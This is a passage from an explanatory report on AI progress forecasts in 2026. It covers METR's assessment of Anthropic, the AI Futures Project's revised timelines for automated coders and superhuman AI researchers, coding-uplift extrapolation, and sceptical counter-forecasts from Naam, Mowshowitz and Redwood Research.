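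METR saw no evidence of a shortage of data, computing power or algorithmic ideas that would stop progress at Anthropic within 12 months. It isn't confident of this, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

### The forecasts of November 2026

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has revised its forecasts several times in 2026. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) shortened the estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 months (Kokotajlo) and 4.5 months (Lifland). Kokotajlo also moved his median date for an "automated coder", an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

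By August the group relied less on the time horizon. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, explain that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They now give the most weight to *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers, and extrapolate the uplift minus one. If engineers work 1.5 times as fast, repeated doubling takes the extra 0.5 to 1, 2 and 4, so the uplift rises to 2, 3 and 5. An uplift has a more direct meaning for a company than a time horizon does, but it is harder to measure.

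METR's assessment then changed the forecast. On 10 November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Lifland's previous median was about 2030. Once such AI arrives, a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. The group also gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

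Their argument starts from METR's two estimates. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. *AI 2027* predicted that this speed-up would arrive five months later. With Ord's factor of 1.4 and the same 80%, AI's contribution would be only about 1.3. Their forecast therefore depends heavily on evidence that they, like everyone else outside METR and Anthropic, mostly haven't seen. They also published quickly and say their modelling may contain errors, though they doubt these would change the main conclusion.

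Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi and expects rapid progress, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He worries that some people treat a real possibility as the expected outcome.

Naam is much more sceptical. He expects horizon projections to keep overstating what agents can do on real research, and he estimated OpenAI's 80% horizon on that work at 16 minutes in October 2026. If that horizon doubled every 4.3 months, it would reach about two and a half hours by December 2027. If it doubled every 19 months, as in the rough calculation from OpenAI's March and October results, it would still be under half an hour, though the 19-month figure comes from very little data. Neither horizon would be enough to replace a research staff.

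Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives a forecast under which both camps could be partly right. It forecasts 50% horizons of years to decades by the end of 2026 on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, but 90% horizons of only hours or days. It puts the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 at slightly under 30%. The forecast predates METR's assessment. Rodriguez says that assessment led Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected much less acceleration in 2026, to move towards expecting superintelligence within one to two years.
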